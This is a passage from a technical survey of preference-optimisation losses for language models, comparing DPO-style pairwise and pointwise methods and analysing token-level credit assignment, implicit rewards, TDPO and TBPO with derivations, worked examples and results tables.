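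Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The others, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise, meaning they separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. ASFT, for example, uses ORPO's log-odds $s$ in the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$. The table gives each method's result at its best settings. The mathematics columns average six benchmarks with checkable answers, and GPT models judged the other two.

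| Method | Type | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
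| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

No pairwise method was best on every benchmark. SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, though its confidence interval overlapped DPO's, and lowest of the four methods on mathematics at both sizes. On Mistral 7B, SimPO again had the best Arena-Hard score, but IPO led on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Using a reference model made no consistent difference, except that DPO and IPO did better than most of the methods without one when the supervised stage used only 1–5% of its data.

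Tuning accounts for much of the difference that earlier papers reported between methods. Adjusting $\beta$ alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3 on Llama 8B, and it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points. Liu and colleagues give a case in which lowering $\beta$ reverses the ranking. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and was credited with beating Zephyr, a DPO model trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which scored 13.4, but DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ scored 16.3.

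The tuning was not perfectly equal. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate in the search, so a higher one might have improved them further. SimPO was tested there at a single learning rate with a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$, following its developers' advice. These differences in tuning are a reason not to read much into score differences of one or two points, and Gorbatovski and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

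The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is better supported. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. If the eight methods were labelled "pairwise" or "pointwise" at random, keeping the number of each fixed, the chance of such a complete separation in favour of pairwise methods would be 1 in 70. The separation did not appear on Reddit summaries, where nearly every method exceeded 90%, and it was unclear for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback.

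One possible reason is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. A pairwise loss is unchanged if both scores rise by the same amount, but a pointwise loss depends on that level, so training adjusts a quantity that the data contain no information about. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the network needs for harder pairs. On their account, the disadvantage does not show when a task is so easy that the network has capacity to spare, or so hard that no method does well. They checked the pattern by putting the same score into both kinds of loss. With the forward-KL score on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the pairwise version averaged 28.4% and the pointwise version 27.5%. With a score taken from AlphaPO, a method related to SimPO, the figures were 31.6% and 29.2%.

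## What the DPO loss already says about individual tokens

The losses described so far give each response a single score. DPO's derivation also treats the whole response as one choice, whereas PPO trains the policy token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) removed this mismatch by deriving the DPO loss token by token. Their derivation shows what each token's log-ratio would mean in an ideally trained policy. Tests on real models suggest that the log-ratios carry some of this information, but not enough to locate errors reliably.

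### Generation as a series of decisions

In the token-level decision process, the text so far is again the state, $s_t$, and the next token is the action, $a_t$. Appending the token deterministically gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The response ends with an end-of-sequence token. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the process in its final state after that token, so that short and long responses fit the same step limit.

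Each token can have its own reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model then applies to the sum of these rewards over each response. Standard RLHF is the special case in which only the last token has a nonzero reward, which is the reward model's score.

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the most that any policy can expect to obtain from state $s$ onwards, counting future rewards minus $\beta$ times future log-ratios. The soft Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the next token is fixed as $a$. The soft Bellman equation links them:

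$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta},$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. The soft value lies between the average of $Q^*$ under the reference model, which it approaches when $\beta$ is large, and the maximum of $Q^*$, which it approaches when $\beta$ is small. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

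This is the same closed-form solution of the RLHF objective, applied to one token instead of a whole response. The soft value normalises the token distribution, as the partition function does for whole responses, and at the start of the response $V^*(s_1)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Rafailov and colleagues define $Q^*$ slightly differently, to include $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, so the optimal policy is a softmax of $Q^*/\beta$. A language model also applies a softmax to its logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens, so its logits can serve as the Q-function of some reward. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*, refers to this. They prove that reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the ends of responses, which is possible because text only grows and never returns to an earlier state. Earlier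 results of this kind relied on discounting later rewards, which RLHF does not normally do.

### Recovering the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and substituting the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

A token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is its reward plus the change in soft value that it brings about. This is the token's advantage under the optimal policy. (*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) works with the reference policy's advantage instead, as the next section explains.)

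In the sum over a response of $T$ tokens, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_1).$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_1)$ cancels in the difference between the two sums, just as $Z(x)$ did. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy gives the ordinary DPO loss, with no change to the training procedure. The same paper uses these token rewards to argue that chosen responses should lose probability during training. A later section examines this argument.

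The cancellation depends on there being no randomness between tokens. Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending DPO to multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents, where the next state also depends on what a user or a website does. The Bellman equation would then average the value over possible next states, while the recorded conversation contains only one of them. The difference between that state's value and the average would remain in the sum, so a response could receive credit for a lucky reply.

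### A tree with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only a and b, every response has two tokens, and the reference model assigns each token probability one half. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the response aa receive a reward of 2 at the end while the other three receive 0.

After a first a, the soft value is $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12) \approx 1.434$. After a first b, it is 0 because no reward is available. At the root, it is $\log(\tfrac12 e^{1.434} + \tfrac12) \approx 0.954$. The changes in value give the implicit reward of each token.

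| Response | Final reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward, first token | Implicit reward, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| ab | 0 | 0.10 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| ba | 0 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| bb | 0 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The first a has a credit of 0.48, even though the only reward comes at the end, because it raises the soft value from 0.954 to 1.434. In ab, the first token has the same credit, and only the second token's credit is negative. In ba, the second token's credit is zero because a reward was already impossible after the first token. The credits in each response sum to its final reward minus 0.954, so the sum for aa is 2 higher than the sum for any other response.

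This kind of credit depends on the reference model as well as on the reward. If the reference model followed a first `a` with another `a` 90% of the time, the two tokens of `aa` would get credits of 0.55 and 0.09. The second token is as necessary as before, but it gets little credit because the reference model would probably have written it anyway. A token can therefore have a small log-ratio and still be important to the response.

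### What the labels do and do not identify

Preference labels cannot reveal when a reward arrived. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, that is zero at the end of every response, and define

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms telescope, so each response's total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_1)$. This change is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it leaves every preference probability unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such terms, known as potential-based shaping, also preserves the optimal policy. In the tree, a potential of 2 after the first a moves the whole reward of aa to its first token and gives ab a reward of 2 followed by a penalty of 2. Comparisons between complete responses cannot distinguish this reward from the original, however many are collected.

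DPO selects one member of each such family, the advantage. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 at every state, so $e^{r/\beta}$ must average to 1 over the reference model's next tokens. Only one potential, the soft value, achieves this. Rafailov and colleagues show that, despite this restriction, DPO can represent the preferences and the optimal policy for any token-level reward, provided that the two responses in each pair start at the same prompt and run to the end.

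The choice is unique only for a policy that fits the preferences between all possible responses. Many different policies can fit a finite dataset. Suppose the tree's data consist of many comparisons of aa with ba, in which judges choose aa 88% of the time, as the rewards imply. A policy that picks a as the first token 88% of the time and picks the second token at random fits these data perfectly. It gives all the credit to the first token and writes ab 44% of the time instead of 10%. Comparisons of aa with ab would reveal the mistake.

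Real datasets rarely contain such complementary comparisons for a given prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore describe token-level credit as weakly identified in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, because many ways of dividing the total credit among tokens fit the same label on the whole response. In practice, the division depends on what the network has learned from other prompts.

### Tokens that both responses share

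If two responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens occur in the same states, so their log-ratios and gradients cancel exactly in $h_\theta$. In a comparison of aa with ab, the loss depends only on the second token. A word that appears in both responses after they diverge does not generally cancel, because the text before it differs.

When two solutions share ten correct steps and differ in the eleventh, the DPO loss usefully acts directly only on the part that differs. The pair provides no direct evidence about the shared steps, and training can change their probabilities only as a side effect of updating the network's parameters. A dataset of only such pairs would not teach the policy how to begin a solution.

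With length normalisation, the log-probabilities of tokens in a shared opening no longer cancel. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each shared token's log-probability has a net weight of $\beta(1/100 - 1/200)$ in SimPO. Training then makes the shared opening more likely only because the chosen response is shorter, and would make it less likely if the chosen response were longer.

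After the responses diverge, DPO gives every token equal weight, including harmless tokens in the rejected response. Credit can become more selective only across many pairs, when harmless phrases appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses and their updates average out. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make a related objection to methods that sum step scores and train on whether the final answer is correct. Summing makes every step equally responsible for the outcome, even though a single wrong step can ruin a solution.

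### The altered summaries

Rafailov and colleagues examined how a Pythia-2.8B model that they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries assigned credit to individual tokens. One post described a job interview, and its correct summary mentioned an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then computed the implicit reward of each token. The altered tokens received low rewards, while the rewards for the rest of the summary changed little. The second error received a low reward even though the first was already in the model's context. They give two similar examples, in which the errors are an invented "busted knee" and a misplaced "iPhone".

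Three hand-picked examples cannot show how often this works, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. The altered words are also very unlikely given the posts. DPO may have made the policy more confident in general, which would lower the log-ratio of any unlikely word, even if the policy had not learned that the word was a mistake.

### Searching with the policy's own probabilities

The theory also predicts that the first $k$ log-ratios of a response sum to the rewards earned so far, plus the soft value of the current state, minus the soft value of the starting state. Any comparison of partial responses must therefore include the value of what may follow, as Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

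They also measured how early differences in quality appear by cutting the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, having a language model complete each beginning several times, and scoring the results with a reward model. Completions of chosen beginnings scored higher than completions of rejected ones from very early on. The gap kept growing with length, but more and more slowly, so early tokens seem to account for much of the difference. However, the experiment measures the expected reward when an ordinary model writes the rest of the response, which may differ from the optimal soft value.

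If the reference log-probabilities are moved to the other side, the same identity applies to search:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[ r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) \big] + V^*(s_{k+1}) - V^*(s_1).$$

Ranking partial responses by their probability under the optimal policy is thus equivalent to ranking them by reward so far, reference log-probability and future value combined. Ordinary beam search extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. With an ideal DPO policy, it should do the same job as a search guided by a separate value network, which other methods train.

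Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B policies trained at three values of $\beta$. The policies summarised 256 held-out Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred human summaries. Keeping five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 is known to prefer long answers. They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect implicit reward.

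A 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model trained with PPO behaved similarly. Two beams improved its win rate and shortened its summaries, while five or seven made them longer and worse, so the decline is not specific to DPO. Beam search might also improve summaries from a model without any preference training, which weakens the DPO model's gain at five beams as evidence for the theory.

### Can implicit rewards locate errors?

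Later examples were less favourable. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a school-level mathematics problem where a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks, in both the right and the wrong answer, and overlooked important figures such as "$7" and "$133". *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds DPO's token rewards imprecise in a single UltraFeedback pair. Both papers use their examples to introduce a competing method, so the examples are no more representative than the altered summaries.

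Gao and colleagues ran a test with ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. For each solution, a verifier has to find the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) defines the F1 score as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that approves everything therefore scores zero, while one that finds the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and approves 72% of correct ones scores about 42.

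Gao and colleagues trained four models with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They scored each step by summing the log-ratios of its tokens, multiplying by $\beta$, and applying the logistic function to get a probability. They compared DPO with another method that needs only final-answer labels, which trains the log-ratio at every prefix to predict whether the final answer will be right. The last two columns give accuracy when each reward model chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 sampled solutions, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks.

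| Model | Finding errors (F1): DPO | Finding errors (F1): prefix training | Choosing a solution: DPO | Choosing a solution: prefix training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 19.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |

Prefix training helps much more with finding errors than with choosing between complete solutions. Weak identification would produce this pattern, since a model can learn good totals and still divide them badly among the steps. The gain in F1 shrinks from 11.3 points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest, so larger models may divide the credit better without prefix training, though four models from two families are too few to be sure.

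DPO has difficulty partly because the training solutions had labelled stages such as "assess" and "verify", which the ProcessBench solutions lack. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a more general weakness of this kind. They used the same data, loss and starting model to compare implicit reward models with explicit ones that compute a score from the network's internal representations. The implicit models relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalised worse, especially when the wording changed.

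*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists ProcessBench averages of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, two 2024 models that were only prompted to judge the solutions. Math-Shepherd-7B, a verifier trained on automatically generated step labels, averaged 31.5. DPO's 42.4 with Qwen3-8B is respectable for a method that never sees a step label, although its lead over Math-Shepherd may reflect a stronger starting model. The score is still far too low to trust DPO's verdict on a particular step.

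Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, suggest that some of the noise occurs early in training. They tracked implicit token rewards through a DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on often did not have the largest rewards at the end. Between later checkpoints, the rewards also fluctuated more at positions where the reference model's uncertainty about the next token was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and fluctuation size. But these measurements compare the policy with later versions of itself, so they show that the rewards stabilise, not that they become correct.

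Token rewards might be useful for training even if they locate errors poorly. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with token rewards from a 70-billion-parameter DPO model, and compared this with training on a reward model that scores only the complete response. The figures are average accuracies on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

| Source of reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
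|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO token rewards | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Separately trained token scores | 52.6% | 53.3% |

DPO's token rewards helped slightly with PPO and hurt slightly with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Training the small policy directly with DPO on the same preference pairs gave 49.0%, better than either. The separately trained scores come from Chen and colleagues' method, which learns from the same pairs but does not tie a token's score to the probability of generating it. Their larger gains suggest that preferences between whole responses can be used to assign useful credit to individual tokens, but that a DPO model's log-ratio is a poor way to do so.

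## Token-level objectives with their own divergence terms

A token's log-ratio compares the policy and the reference model only on the token that appears in the response, so it does not measure how training changed the probabilities of the other tokens that could have come next. Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) adds a term that covers the whole vocabulary at every position. Token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), published at ICML 2026, applies the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens instead of whole responses. Both methods are designed to produce a different policy from the one that minimises the DPO loss.

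### TDPO's objective at each prefix

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* measures drift with the sequential KL divergence. This adds up, over the positions of a recorded response, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

$$D_\theta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

When TDPO's developers trained a model with DPO on IMDb film reviews, the sequential KL rose much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. They took this as a sign that DPO controls the policy poorly on rejected responses, making its output less fluent and varied.

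Their remedy starts from a separate problem for every prefix $s$ in the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $A_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z) - V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the reference policy's advantage. $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$ is the expected reward if the next token is $z$ and the reference model generates the rest, and $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the expected reward if the reference model generates the next token too. The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO. If a policy's tokens have an average advantage of at least zero at every prefix, its expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's.

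Since $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the same for every token, it does not affect the solution, which has the familiar form:

$$\hat\pi(z \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta}.$$

### Where the forward KL comes from

Solving for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, plus $\beta \log Z(s)$. In DPO's derivation, the single partition function depended only on the prompt, so it cancelled. Here each prefix has its own partition function, so once the two responses diverge, their partition functions differ and do not cancel.

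Rewriting the preference model in advantages removes them. By the same telescoping as with soft values, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' summed advantages. An advantage is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ minus its average over the reference model's next tokens, and $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the same for all of them, so the subtraction removes it:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \log \frac{\hat\pi(z' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid s)} = \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat\pi\big).$$

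The per-prefix objective contains only a reverse KL. The forward KL appears because the average log-ratio under the reference model is a forward KL with its sign reversed. Summing over tokens and replacing $\hat\pi$ with the trainable policy gives the loss of TDPO1, the first version of the method:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta h_\theta - \beta\big[D_\theta(y_l) - D_\theta(y_w)\big]\Big).$$

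Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $h_\theta = 8$, and the sequential KL is 3 on the chosen response and 9 on the rejected one. DPO's margin is 0.8 and the pair's weight is 0.31. TDPO1 subtracts 0.6 from the margin, which raises the weight to 0.45, so the pair influences training for longer.

### A one-step improvement on the reference model

DPO and TDPO1 can fit the same preferences between whole responses, but they divide the total reward differently among tokens. DPO requires the exponential of a token's log-ratio to average 1 over next tokens drawn from the reference model, while TDPO1 requires the token's score to average 0. Each condition allows only one division of the total reward, and the one TDPO1 allows leads to $\hat\pi$ rather than the optimum of the RLHF objective.

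The earlier two-token tree, where $\beta$ is 1 and only aa earns a reward, of 2, shows the difference. The reference model completes aa half the time after a first "a", so $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 there and 0 after a first "b". TDPO1's ideal policy therefore starts with "a" with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The RLHF optimum replaces this 1 with the soft value 1.434, which accounts for the improved policy also choosing the second token better.

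| | RLHF optimum | One-step improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first token is "a" | 0.808 | 0.731 |
| Probability of "a" after a first "a" | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Probability of aa | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Expected reward minus KL penalty | 0.954 | 0.937 |

The reference model scores 0.5 on the last row, so the one-step policy obtains most of the possible gain. The one-step policy can do much worse when a good answer needs several tokens that the reference model rarely writes together. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference model follows a first "a" with another "a" only 10% of the time, and every response that starts with "b" earns 0.5. Then $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.2 for "a" and 0.5 for "b", and the one-step policy starts with "a" about 5% of the time. The RLHF optimum almost always starts with "a", because it would then write the second "a" and earn the reward of 2.

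### TDPO2, the stop-gradient and the cost

TDPO1's extra term enters the loss with opposite signs for the two responses, so training reduces the sequential KL on the rejected response and increases it on the chosen one. Leaving aside the pair's weight and $\beta$, DPO pushes up the logit of a token in the chosen response with strength $1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, while TDPO1 does so with strength $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$. If the reference model gives the token 50% and the policy has reached 99%, DPO's push has fallen to 0.01, but TDPO1's is still 0.5.

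TDPO's developers preferred stable training to fast training, so they modified the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta h_\theta - \alpha\beta\big[D_\theta(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}\big(D_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant when the trainer computes gradients. The sequential KL on the chosen response still affects the pair's weight, but training no longer pushes it up. The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the whole term and is usually 0.5. With $\alpha = 0$ the loss is DPO's. These changes come from an analysis of gradients, not from the per-prefix objective, so the derivation of $\hat\pi$ applies only to TDPO1.

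Both versions need the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models at every position, whereas DPO needs only one number per response from the reference model. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 1,024-token input to Gemma produces about 262 million next-token probabilities, nearly a tenth of the number of parameters in the 2-billion-parameter model. Storing the reference model's outputs in advance also becomes impractical. For a million pairs of 300-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000, they would need about 150 terabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 8 megabytes for DPO. In timings from *TokenRatio*, the paper that introduced TBPO, TDPO took 2 hours 29 minutes and DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes on the same four GPUs.

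### Has TDPO's advantage held up?

TDPO's developers repeated the IMDb test with GPT-2 Large, measuring reward against sequential KL every 100 steps. They ran DPO only at $\beta = 0.1$. TDPO1 reached a higher reward than DPO at a given divergence, and TDPO2 did better still, although the reward was hard to improve when $\alpha$ was 1 or more. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) later compared the methods on the same task at 17 values of $\beta$. TDPO1 again reached high rewards, at a larger KL divergence, but TDPO2 diverged slightly more than TDPO1 without reaching a higher reward.

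TDPO's main claimed advantage is that it improves accuracy and diversity together. The evidence came from Pythia-2.8B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, with diversity measured across 25 sampled responses per prompt. Yin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemma-2 on UltraFeedback. Their entropy measure differs from the original, so entropies are comparable only within each experiment.

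| Method | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: entropy | Gemma-2: accuracy | Gemma-2: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 | 59.9% | 1.66 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 | 63.2% | 1.65 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 | 64.2% | 1.68 |

The accuracy gain recurred but was smaller, and the diversity gain almost disappeared. The original DPO baseline also looks weak. In the f-DPO experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues reported 67.2% for DPO with the same model and dataset, which matches TDPO2's accuracy. Their forward KL result, 54.3%, is close to the 54.7% in the TDPO paper. If both groups measured accuracy the same way, TDPO2's advantage over DPO comes mostly from an undertrained or poorly tuned baseline.

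Results on response quality are no more favourable. TDPO's developers reported that GPT-4 preferred TDPO2's answers to those of DPO and PPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. *TGDPO* (2025) compared TDPO with DPO in five set-ups, using Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, TDPO's win rate was 0.4 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, 0.5 points higher on Arena-Hard and 1.7 points lower on MT-Bench. Yin and colleagues compared both DPO and TDPO2 with their own method. With the smaller Gemma, their method won 51.7% of length-controlled comparisons against DPO and 50.9% against TDPO2. The order was reversed in raw win rates, which were 50.8% against DPO and 54.0% against TDPO2.

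Jun Wang of University College London co-wrote the TDPO paper and the papers by Yin and Christopoulou, so the later tests of TDPO are not fully independent. Their results were still less favourable to TDPO2 than those in the original paper. On this evidence, TDPO performs about as well as DPO but uses more computing resources.

### A Bradley–Terry model for tokens

TDPO still treats a preference as a comparison between whole responses. TBPO's developers object that this leaves the quality of individual decisions implicit. They pair the $t$-th token of the chosen response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one, each following its own prefix, and give the chosen token a probability of winning:

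$$p(y_w^t \succ y_l^t \mid s_w^t, s_l^t) = \sigma\big(S(s_w^t, y_w^t) - S(s_l^t, y_l^t)\big).$$

The score $S$ is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in TBPO-Q and $A_{\text{ref}}$ in TBPO-A. Substituting the formulas from TDPO's derivation turns the difference in scores into a margin for each position:

$$u_t = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid s_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid s_w^t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid s_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid s_l^t)} - \log w_t\right].$$

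The weight $w_t$ depends only on the two prefixes and corrects for the fact that the tokens follow different text.

| Variant | $\log w_t$ | How training estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| TBPO-Q | $\log Z(s_l^t) - \log Z(s_w^t)$ | A small network on top of the language model's last layer predicts $\log Z$ |
| TBPO-A | Forward KL at $s_l^t$ minus forward KL at $s_w^t$ | A single-token estimate replaces the sum over the vocabulary |

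In TBPO-Q, when the chosen prefix is already ahead, $w_t$ is less than 1, so the loss attributes part of the lead to the earlier tokens. The small network's gradients do not reach the language model. In TBPO-A, the forward KL estimate for a token drawn from the reference model is $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference model's. The average of this estimate over such tokens equals the forward KL.

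TBPO-Q and TBPO-A are different preference models, although *TokenRatio* attributes their similar results to a nearly identical target. By definition, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is $A_{\text{ref}}$ plus $V_{\text{ref}}$, so their scores differ by the values of the two prefixes. If the reward comes only at the end of the response, TBPO-Q compares how promising the two responses are so far, including the current token, while TBPO-A compares how much the current token improved each of them. The models disagree most when one response is well ahead.

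TBPO applies the sequence-level Bregman loss described earlier to $e^{-u_t}$ at each position and averages over the length of the shorter response. At the default settings, the gradient weight for a pair of tokens is $(1+e^{-u_t})/4$. This weight starts at one half and never falls below one quarter, so training keeps widening the gap between the two tokens however large it already is. Any limit on this growth must come from averaging over positions, a low learning rate and a single pass over the data.

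### What TBPO's theorem guarantees

*TokenRatio* proves that the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal policy for TDPO's per-prefix objective. "Optimal" here means the one-step improvement $\hat\pi$, which on the tree starts with "a" 73% of the time rather than 81%. The theorem assumes that the network can represent any policy, that the token-level preference model is true, and that the weights $w_t$ are exact. Its proof also assumes that the data cover every possible combination of prefixes and tokens. For TBPO-A, the exact weight depends on the optimal policy, so training uses the current policy instead.

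The most doubtful assumption concerns how token probabilities combine into response probabilities. The derivation defines the probability that one prefix beats another as the product of the probabilities for their tokens. If every token comparison were even, each of two ten-token prefixes would beat the other with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. The product is the probability that one response wins all ten separate comparisons, which is not what a judge reports.

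### Does each chosen token beat its counterpart?

Judges label whole responses, so the training loss treats the chosen response's token as the winner at every position. For example, a chosen response might have four tokens with advantages of 1, 1, −1 and 1, where the third token is a mistake from which the response recovers. If every token in the rejected response has an advantage of 0 and all reward comes at the end, the total reward gap is 2, so judges prefer the chosen response 88% of the time.

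| Position | Gap in advantage | Chosen token wins (TBPO-A) | Gap in expected final reward | Chosen token wins (TBPO-Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |

Under TBPO-A's preference model, the mistaken token should usually lose the comparison, yet the loss rewards the policy for writing it. TBPO-Q does better here because the response is still ahead after the mistake. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 11% for TBPO-A and 41% for TBPO-Q, both far below 88%.

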